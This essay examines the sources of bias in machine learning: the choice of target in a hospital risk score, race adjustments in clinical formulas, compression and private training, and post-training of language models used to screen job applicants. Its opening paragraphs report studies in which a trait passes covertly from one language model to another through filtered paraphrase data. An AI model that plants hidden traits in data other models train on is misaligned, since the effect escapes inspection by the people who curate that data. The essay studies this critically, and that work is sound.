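Companies increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and a trait can pass from one model to the other without appearing in the text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. They removed every paraphrase that mentioned the animal or strayed from the original meaning. A copy of the model trained on the remaining paraphrases named that animal as its favourite up to 19 percentage points more often than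 a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. However, it was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, and the model that wrote the paraphrases and the one trained on them were always versions of the same model. They also did not test prejudice against a group of people, which is very different from a liking for an animal.

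The effect may depend less on the text than on how the second model learns from it. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was usually strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also tended to disappear when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. But they could study only a few open models. The most consistent results come from OpenAI's models, and the company does not reveal how it fine-tunes them.

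## A health-care score: choosing what to predict

A team can build a biased system even from error-free records if it trains the model to predict the wrong thing. The best-documented case is a commercial score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care.

"High-risk care management" programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to one of the largest. They could see its inputs, target and scores, and they had the patients' later medical records.

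### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year the software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

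Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Physical measurements supported this comparison, which could have been misleading if doctors diagnosed one group more readily. At the same scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

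To estimate how this gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a corrected list by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but it overstates what a better model could achieve, because the simulation ranked people by illnesses that nobody could have known about in advance.

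Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those identified, so an auditor who checked for statistical parity by comparing selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the score favoured them.

### Accurate about the wrong thing

The software predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and its score was close to calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

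The score was badly calibrated for illness, because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

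Suppose each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of spending if the patient is white and $4,000 if the patient is Black. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $20,000. A hospital that admits everyone with a forecast of at least $20,000 would therefore require Black patients to have one more condition than white patients. This happens even though every bill in its database is correct and every forecast is exact, so collecting more bills would not fix it.

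The software did this without data on anyone's race. In the example, a model given only the number of conditions would forecast the same cost for everyone with five conditions. To separate the groups, it needs another input that reflects how much care people get for a given illness, such as last year's bills.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital's records to test a model without such inputs. They kept future cost as the target but withheld past costs and demographic details, which reduced the number of inputs from 150 to 128. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

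They prove that, in a simple linear setting, leaving out an input can improve predictions of the true quantity. This happens if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input helps predict the recorded stand-in but is either unrelated to the true quantity or related to it in the opposite direction. Past bills are such an input in the example above, because they add no information about illness once the number of medical conditions is known. Dropping columns is data repair in the plainest sense, and it helped even without a better target. But a team can choose the right columns only if it already knows that it cares about illness and not cost.

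### Three targets compared

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

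| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, though the differences were less than five percentage points. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. A developer who compared only the accuracy figures could reasonably have picked any of the three.

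Total cost is a questionable target even for a hospital that wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care. The model that predicted avoidable costs identified more of the spending that a programme can prevent.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

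The researchers then contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams kept the same sample, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias. The teams calculated the improvement from existing records before any hospital had used the new score, so the result does not show how the score would affect patients' care.

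### Is a better label better data?

Defenders of data repair can cite the study itself, in which Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases can be fixed without new statistical techniques and that developers must "change the data we feed the algorithm". Critics reply that nobody found a wrong entry in the data. The new target came from a judgement about what the programme was for. *Introducing the Team Card*, a 2025 paper on the governance of medical AI, traces the bias to how the problem was defined, since the aim could be either to cut costs or to widen access to care.

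This dispute is partly about words. Both sides would keep the same patients and inputs and replace the same column, but they disagree about whether to call that repairing the data or redefining the problem.

They do disagree about whether anyone could find the fault by inspecting the data. This is possible with pulse oximeters, the clip-on sensors that estimate blood oxygen through the skin. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that low oxygen goes unnoticed three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. A blood sample can prove that those readings are wrong, but no such check would find an error in a correct hospital bill. An insurer forecasting next year's budget needs the cost column as it is, and replacing the costs with illness counts would make its forecasts worse.

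I think the critics are right that the only thing wrong with the cost data was how the developers used them. But the defenders are right that the remedy involved linking the scores to medical records, working out which measures of health were meaningful, and building new labels from them. A hospital that agreed about the programme's purpose but did none of this work would still have a biased score.

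*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool meant to make the choice of target easier to check. It compares candidate targets by race, and its developers report that it could identify the least biased of the three targets above from the records of only 1,024 patients.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that a model can meet fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity. In her test, developers name outcomes that the model may predict and one that it should not, and the test checks whether the model predicts every permitted outcome better than the forbidden one. If the test cannot establish this, she wants developers to re-examine the problem they set. In an admissions example, the model passed with gender as the forbidden outcome, but the test was inconclusive for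 race.

The health-care score predicts cost well, so it would probably pass Coston's test if its developers named high cost as the permitted outcome and race as the forbidden one. It would probably fail if they instead named illness as the permitted outcome and cost as the forbidden one. The test can therefore expose a bad target only after someone has suspected it, just as AEquity can choose only among the targets people give it.

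### Recorded illness is also a stand-in

Predicting illness instead of cost doesn't solve the problem, because medical records show only the illnesses that someone noticed. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared medical records with blood tests from UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among 186,449 participants, 19 percent of those with blood values in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The figure for anaemia was 62 percent.

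The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood tests, then used each model to choose which tenth of the undiagnosed people to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 26 percent fewer people with values in the diabetic range, and 29 percent fewer in the anaemic range, than those trained on the blood tests.

For diabetes, the whole difference between the two models came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32 percent of the undiagnosed cases among them, and the one trained on blood tests found 89 percent. To find that many, the blood-test model selected 74 percent of non-white participants without a diagnosis, while the diagnosis model selected 26 percent. Only about 3 percent of the people selected this way had a result in the diabetic range, and some of these may not have had diabetes. The test measures sugar attached to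 red blood cells and can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so the blood-test label, although better, may have a measurement bias of its own.

A team also cannot assume that records always understate illness in minority groups. Among participants with blood values in the anaemic range, 57 percent of non-white people already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36 percent of white people.

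Judging a model by later diagnoses is no safeguard either. Of the main anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at detecting anaemia already present at enrolment. It had learned to predict whom doctors would diagnose, so an auditor who judged the models by later diagnoses would have chosen it.

A target closer to what patients want can even introduce new inequality. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, discuss models that help doctors decide whom to screen for lung cancer. Some predict the chance of cancer, while another predicts the years of life that screening would add, which seems more relevant. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, for reasons that include income and where they live, so a model that predicts years gained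 may give them lower priority because they are likely to die sooner of something else.

### Removing race from clinical formulas

Other medical formulas were biased because they included race, which the care-management score left out. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999, the standard formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, by 21 percent at first and by 16 percent in a later version. The theory was that Black people have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. Patients not yet on dialysis generally qualify for a transplant referral when the estimate falls to about 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 under the later formula, and had to get sicker to qualify.

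The US transplant network banned the race adjustment in July 2022. From January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) examined the results at a large transplant centre in Chicago. Of 274 patients who might have been eligible, 109 regained an average of 2.7 years. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney.

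Another 104 patients gained nothing because the centre could not find old test results that would qualify them. Obayemi and colleagues recommend helping patients find those results, which is ordinary data work. Their claim that the restored time "undoubtedly saved the lives of Black patients" goes beyond their evidence, because they had no comparison group to show how many of the 27 would have received a kidney anyway. When kidneys are scarce, moving one person up the list makes someone else wait longer. The case for correcting the list is that the old formula had put Black patients in the wrong place.

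Race also affected which donated kidneys surgeons used. In 2024 the transplant network dropped the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index that rates the quality of donated kidneys. According to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, the share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons used then rose from 66.9 to 71.5 percent, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1 to 72.1 percent. But within each of the four quality bands, surgeons used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than before. The overall share still rose because many of these kidneys had moved into better bands, where surgeons accept nearly all of them. The number of Black donors' kidneys in the best band rose from 300 to 711. An auditor who compared only kidneys with similar ratings would have missed the overall gain.

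Removing race from a formula does not always help the group that the old formula singled out. Coots and colleagues point out that Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer in the United States, and that some doctors favour models that include race partly because these models identify more high-risk patients from minority groups. Removing race from such a model could mean fewer scans for Black patients who need them.

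Coots and colleagues are equally critical of forcing screening rates to match. In the trial data they examined, 74 percent of Black patients and 62 percent of white patients had a cancer risk above the recommended threshold of 2 percent. To bring the Black rate down to 62 percent, doctors would have to raise the threshold for Black patients to about 2.6 percent, and so refuse scans to people who would probably benefit. They argue that researchers should judge a formula by its effects on patients' health. Their argument is persuasive if the risk estimates are right for each group, but a biased target would make them wrong.

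For some formulas, nobody has published the figures needed to make that judgement. An older calculator estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave lower chances to Black and Hispanic women than to similar white women, and critics feared that doctors were therefore steering Black and Hispanic women towards surgery. Its developers replaced it with a version that leaves out race and is about as accurate overall. They did not report the new version's accuracy for each group, or how often it would lead doctors to recommend a vaginal birth.

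## Compressed and private models: the same data, different errors

A developer with a sensible target, accurate labels and a fixed set of examples still has to choose how to train the model, and that choice can change which people the model makes mistakes about. The clearest evidence comes from two routine engineering steps: compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs on a phone, and private training, which keeps it from revealing the personal records it learned from. Researchers can hold the data fixed for each step and compare the errors.

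### Why average error favours common cases

Ordinary training looks for the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) ÷ n.

Every example counts once in the loss, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 95 percent of the examples come from a majority and 5 percent from a minority, the loss is the error rate, and training could produce either of two models.

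| | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 30% | 5.30% |
| Model B | 5% | 12% | 5.35% |

Training selects model A. The majority group is 19 times the size of the minority (95 to 5), so a one-point reduction in the majority's error offsets an increase of up to 19 points in the minority's.

This trade-off between the two groups arises only if the model cannot predict well for both. A large network often has enough weights to learn the rare patterns along with the common ones. If something limits what it can learn, dropping the rare patterns raises the average error least.

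### Removing weights from a face classifier

Pruning shrinks a network by setting many of its weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested pruning on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a network that classified each person as blond or not. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training photographs and blond men 0.85 percent. The researchers removed between 30 and 99 percent of the weights and trained 30 networks at each level, because a network's random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its examples, also affects its errors.

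Overall accuracy was 94.7 percent without pruning, 94.1 percent with 90 percent of the weights removed, and 93.4 percent with 95 percent removed. The errors added by removing 95 percent of the weights were unevenly spread.

| Before → after pruning | All errors | Blond people missed | Others wrongly called blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.3% → 6.6% | 22.0% → 29.6% | 2.7% → 3.1% |
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
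| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 21.4% → 28.6% | 2.6% → 2.7% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 24.5% → 33.1% | 3.2% → 4.3% |

The gap in total error rates between older and younger people nearly tripled, from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The comparison by sex is less clear than the paper suggests. Hooker and colleagues stress that the rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by half, compared with 6 percent for women, but the increase for men was less than half a percentage point. Among people who were blond, pruning added more misses for women than for men. The full network had the worst failure before any pruning, missing 63 percent of blond men. Blond men were so rare that the network could call nearly every man "not blond" and barely lower its average accuracy.

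Quantization, another way to shrink a model, keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. It seems to do less damage than removing weights. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on ImageNet's thousand categories. Removing 70 percent of the weights, which saves very roughly as much as 8-bit storage, shifted the relative accuracy of 372 categories by more than chance would explain. The two 8-bit methods tested shifted 119 and 144.

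Careful pruning need not widen gaps. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) also used the celebrity photographs, but they trained for longer and pruned with a method that compares weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer. They removed 90 to 95 percent of the weights without a significant rise in bias, though bias grew beyond that. They used a different measure, how far a model exaggerates the link between a trait and a group, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

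The number of traits a network learned to recognise mattered more than moderate pruning. An unpruned network trained only to recognise big noses exaggerated their link with sex by about 11 percentage points, while one trained on the same photographs with labels for all 40 traits in the collection exaggerated it by about 3.

### Training that protects privacy

A trained model can leak information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits the leak by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. For any set of possible results, and any two datasets that differ in a single record,

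P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure.

The usual way to train a network under this guarantee adds two steps to ordinary training: clipping and noise. The algorithm draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. It then "clips" any gradient longer than a fixed limit, shrinking it to that limit. Next it sums the gradients and adds random noise, in proportion to the limit, so that nobody can detect the contribution of one record. Finally it adjusts the weights by the noisy average and draws another batch.

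In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) show how this affects rare examples. They deleted most of the eights from a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving 500 against about 6,000 of each other digit. A network fits rare examples badly at first, so their gradients are long. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient length was 12 for the eights and below 3 for the common digits. A limit of 1 on gradient length cuts a gradient of length 3 to a third of its size and one of length 12 to a twelfth.

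The noise added after clipping does further harm. A batch of 256 images contains two or three eights and nearly 30 of each common digit. Clipping limits each image's push on the weights to 1, so the eights together can push by at most 2 or 3. The noise is equally strong for every digit. It has little effect when 30 images push in the same direction, but it can overwhelm the push from two.

| Training method | Accuracy on eights |
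|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Clipping or noise alone did limited damage, because the eights' large gradients could overcome the noise if they weren't clipped, and their clipped gradients could still add up if no noise was added. With both, accuracy on twos, a common digit, fell only from 99 to 98 percent. The test's privacy guarantee was not even strict, since an ε of 6.23 lets one record change the probability of a result about 500-fold.

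Extra passes through the data left the gap unchanged and used up more of the privacy allowance, because each pass can leak more information about the records. Larger batches narrowed the gap but also weakened privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces.

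A later study by de Oliveira and colleagues (2023) suggested that the disparity mostly disappears if developers tune settings such as the learning rate for private training, instead of reusing those that suit ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues could not confirm this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). In their tests, tuning often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the disparity. Whether a disparity appeared depended on the dataset and the measure. On a set of American income records, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in how well the model ranked people. Tuning also leaks some information because it uses the private records again.

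### Compressed speech and language models

Recent studies of speech recognition resemble the early ones on images. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, then retrained the small component that connects that part to a language model. They used the same training recordings each time.

| Share of words wrong | No layers removed | Two removed | Eight removed |
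|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Black speakers | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| Asian speakers | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |

After the first cut, the system looked slightly better overall but got worse for the group it already served worst. By the last cut, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the ratio stayed close to two throughout, so one could also describe the damage as proportional. On another set of recordings, gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

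The small rise after the first cut is also less certain than it looks, because Kolluri and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. Their significance test accounts for chance in which recordings were tested, but not in training. In the same step, the error rate for Native American speakers fell by 2.5 points.

The evidence for large language models is mixed. Many tests use questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two customers, one young and one old, forgot a password. The correct answer is that one can't tell. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models on about 12,000 such questions, five times each, at decreasing levels of precision. They then counted the questions to which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer but a lower-precision version gave it at least once.

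| Newly stereotyped | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

This way of counting exaggerates the harm, because a question that starts with no stereotyped answers can only get worse. Questions that had drawn mostly stereotyped answers drew fewer of them after compression. But the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 percent at full precision to 24.2 percent at 3 bits, as the models answered "unknown" less often.

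In a broader study, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared 50 quantized models with their originals on 13 sets of questions and found that bias was as likely to fall as to rise. The averages stayed stable, but up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased, mostly where the original model's answers had been uncertain. Bias could also fall for one group and rise for another. In the quantized versions of one model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 percent and those about men rose by 7 percent.

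In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that quantized models showed slightly more stereotyping and less toxic language, and that gaps between groups were mostly no wider than before quantization. An apparent reduction in bias may just mean that the model works less well. *UniComp* (2026) reports that some pruned models resisted instructions to prefer one social group over another, probably because they had become worse at following instructions.

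*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models under 11 methods and found that mild compression preserved obscure facts about as well as famous ones. In relative terms, the models lost slightly more of the famous ones. This also counts against the idea that compression sacrifices whatever is rare. All these studies used open models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

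### Data and method together

One objection is that balanced data would have prevented these errors. On this view, the model did badly on eights only because someone had deleted nine-tenths of them, and blond men were hard to recognise because the collection had so few. Hooker's 2019 study offers some support, although she later became known for arguing that bias is more than a data problem. Volunteers in the study judged that 20 percent of the images most affected by pruning had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9 percent of other images. The paper suggests that dealing with unusual examples in the data may be better than using so many weights on them.

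Making the groups equal in size does not always solve the problem. Demelius and colleagues cite experiments in which private training hurt one group more even when the groups were the same size, and others in which it hurt the larger group. A group with more varied examples also produces longer gradients, which clipping shortens. Variety is also a property of the data, so the objection still holds in a broad sense, but it no longer implies that collecting equal numbers of examples from each group would be enough.

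The digit experiment shows why it makes little sense to divide the errors between scarce data and private training. With ordinary training, accuracy was 99 percent on 2s, which were common, and 97 percent on 8s, which were scarce, so scarcity alone lowered accuracy by about two points. Private training alone lowered accuracy on 2s by one point. With both, accuracy on 8s was 22 points below the 99 percent baseline, and 19 of those points appear only when both causes are present. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the 8 as the digit their network missed most often. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, tracing the disparity to clipping, imbalance and differences in the groups' features.

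A developer can therefore change either the data or the training, and may as well choose whichever is easier. More pictures of handwritten eights are easy to collect. A hospital that trains a private model on a rare disease can't find more patients, and it can't count each existing patient ten times, because each record would then have more influence than the privacy guarantee allows. It could instead accept a weaker guarantee or use larger batches.

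Someone compressing a language model can keep 8 bits instead of 3 if there is enough memory, or change how the pruning works. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) modifies a standard pruning method by adding a term that accounts for how the model represents inputs differing only in the group they mention. This reduced the bias from pruning and did not lower accuracy. For the celebrity photographs, Iofinova and colleagues only had to reset the threshold for each trait so that the model predicted the trait as often as it occurred. This almost eliminated the exaggerated links in networks with up to 90 percent of their weights removed, and required no information about anyone's group.

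### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also change the objective itself. Instead of the average loss over everyone, the algorithm minimises

the largest, over all groups, of the average loss within the group.

In practice, it measures each group's loss during training and gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. This resembles Amsterdam's reweighting, except that the weights depend on the model's errors instead of the counts in the data. Of the two models at the start of this section, model B is better under the new objective, because its worst group has an error rate of 12 percent, compared with 30 percent for model A. Ordinary training would also lead to B if the data had equal numbers of majority and minority examples, because the average error would then be 17 percent for A and 8.5 percent for B.

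This raises the majority's error rate, from 4 percent to 5 in the example. The developer must also know each training example's group and decide in advance which groups count. If a group is very small, the model may memorise its few examples without getting better at new ones. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which brings every group's training loss to zero and leaves the objective no errors to correct. If one group's error is high because its labels are unreliable or its photographs are blurred, the algorithm will keep favouring that group, with little benefit and worse results for everyone else. The approach is also hard to combine with privacy protection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that one method for protecting subgroups needs at least 8,000 training iterations on the same data, which would leak far too much information.

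It takes less work to train as usual and apply the worst-group test only when choosing among finished models, as Kolluri and colleagues recommend for compressed speech systems, because only the test recordings then need group labels. In their experiment, removing two layers lowered the share of all words the model got wrong from 21.6 to 21.1 percent. A developer who looked at the average would therefore remove the layers, while one who looked at the worst-served group would keep them and accept the larger model.

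## Language models screening job applicants: bias added after pretraining

Compression and private training change a model's errors as a side effect, whereas post-training is meant to change how a language model behaves. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. In post-training, which includes instruction tuning and alignment, developers train it further on a much smaller set of selected examples and preferences so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. Experiments in which language models choose between job applicants suggest that post-training, which many people expect to reduce the prejudices learned in pretraining, can also add preferences.

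### Choosing between two résumés

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 language models, 20 with post-training and nine without, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the researchers used public labour statistics to invent 100 candidates with different education, experience, grades and skills. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not, and stated these traits in a block of personal information. Each model then had to choose one candidate from each of 70,800 pairs.

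The tuned models picked women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones. They picked disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. Every tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied more.

These percentages are odds in a forced choice, so they sound larger than they are. If a man and a woman have the same qualifications, odds of 1.13 to 1 mean that the model picks the woman about 53 times in 100 and the man 47 times. Being a woman raised an applicant's odds about as much as an extra year of education did, but less than three extra months of work experience did.

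Being disabled lowered the odds by 11 percent for candidates with no work experience, compared with 7 percent for those who had worked before.

### A reversal of past hiring

Wang and colleagues compared the models with human employers, using a review of 169 audit studies, the field experiments with matched applications described earlier.

| Difference in selection | Employers | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
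| Women compared with men | +4% | +13% |
| Black candidates compared with white | −32% | +8% |
| Disabled candidates compared with others | −41% | −6% |

The two columns measure slightly different things, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the model had to reject one of each pair. The size of the human gap also varies by study. In an experiment with Fortune 500 companies, Black applicants got only about 9 percent fewer callbacks. But all the human benchmarks for race show a bias against Black applicants, whereas the models favored them.

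A model that copied past hiring decisions would therefore pick Black candidates less often, just as the models in Sariola and colleagues' experiment copied employers' preference for younger applicants. The language models instead favoured Black candidates, though the untuned ones did so only very slightly.

This rules out simple copying of employers, but the bias could still come from the pretraining text. Besides hiring decisions, that text presumably includes diversity policies, news reports about discrimination and arguments for affirmative action. A model could have learned from any of these that a fair-minded recruiter favours groups that employers used to reject.

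### Did post-training add the preferences or reveal them?

The strongest evidence that post-training adds bias comes from ten pairs of models, each a tuned model and the untuned model it was built from. Wang and colleagues report that tuning increased the advantage for women by 396 percent and for Black candidates by 413 percent, and increased the penalty for disability by 152 percent. They describe this as the first causal evidence that post-training drives these effects.

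There is a problem with the comparison, which is that the untuned models barely responded to anything. Wang and colleagues summarise each model's choices with the formula

log(odds of picking A over B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B),

with one weight for each trait or qualification. A model that picks at random has weights of zero, so it treats men and women equally and also treats surgeons and school-leavers equally. If tuning did nothing except make the choices less random, it would multiply every weight by the same number. The published weights for the matched pairs make it possible to check this.

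| | Weight before tuning | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 5.0 |
| Being Black | 0.0187 | 0.0960 | 5.1 |
| Being disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 4.3 |
| Having in-demand technology skills | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 3.4 |

The weights for women and Black candidates grew only slightly faster than the weights for education and experience, and the starting values are so small and uncertain that the difference could be chance. The penalty for disability grew more slowly than the weight on any qualification, so the extra work experience a disabled candidate needed to offset it fell from about 4.4 months before tuning to about 2.6 months after.

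So the data fit two explanations. Post-training may have taught the models to prefer some groups, or it may have made them able to do the task, which exposed preferences they had learned in pretraining. The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to repair, but hardly to an applicant, because employers will use the tuned model, and its preferences are larger in absolute terms.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) provide a second test, using ten other pairs of untuned and tuned models and 76 occupations that usually require a degree. They used names to signal race and sex, and graduation dates to signal age, and asked each model to choose between two applicants. Tuned models were on average 3.6 percentage points less likely than their untuned versions to pick applicants aged 45 to 58 over younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction.

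Reducing randomness can only magnify existing gaps, so it can't explain all of these shifts. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap before tuning and a 10-point gap against older applicants afterwards. Tuning also nearly eliminated gaps of about 7 points against Black applicants in Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3. Without these two models, the average shift towards Black applicants in the experiment disappears. The average shift towards women was about one point, and half of it came from a single model. Post-training therefore changes specific preferences in some models, but the large and uniform changes in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not recur for race and sex.

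Bone and colleagues also looked at the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model at every stage along with its training data. The age penalty grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from examples of good answers. The same stage most improved the model's ability to choose applicants by their qualifications, so a developer could not have skipped it to avoid the bias without losing that improvement.

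Other disparities existed before tuning and remained afterward. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), Fuentes and Mueller measured how a model internally represents a user's expertise. They recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and for sentences typical of beginners. They used the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a direction for expertise. They then added a remark about the user's race, sex or income to questions from 20 occupations and measured how far the activations moved along that direction.

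The scores differed between groups even where the models' answers did not, and tuning raised the scores without much changing the order of the groups. One tuned model gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the order did not simply reflect prejudice. In a separate hiring test, the tuned models showed no significant gaps by race or sex. But that test used only 111 résumés and could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points, since its margins of error were roughly 4 to 9 points.

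### What the post-training data contain

Defenders of data repair can fairly argue that bias from post-training is still bias from data if people select the post-training examples. That would make repair easier, because a company can inspect a few million examples more easily than most of the internet. The company would still have to find what in the examples causes the bias.

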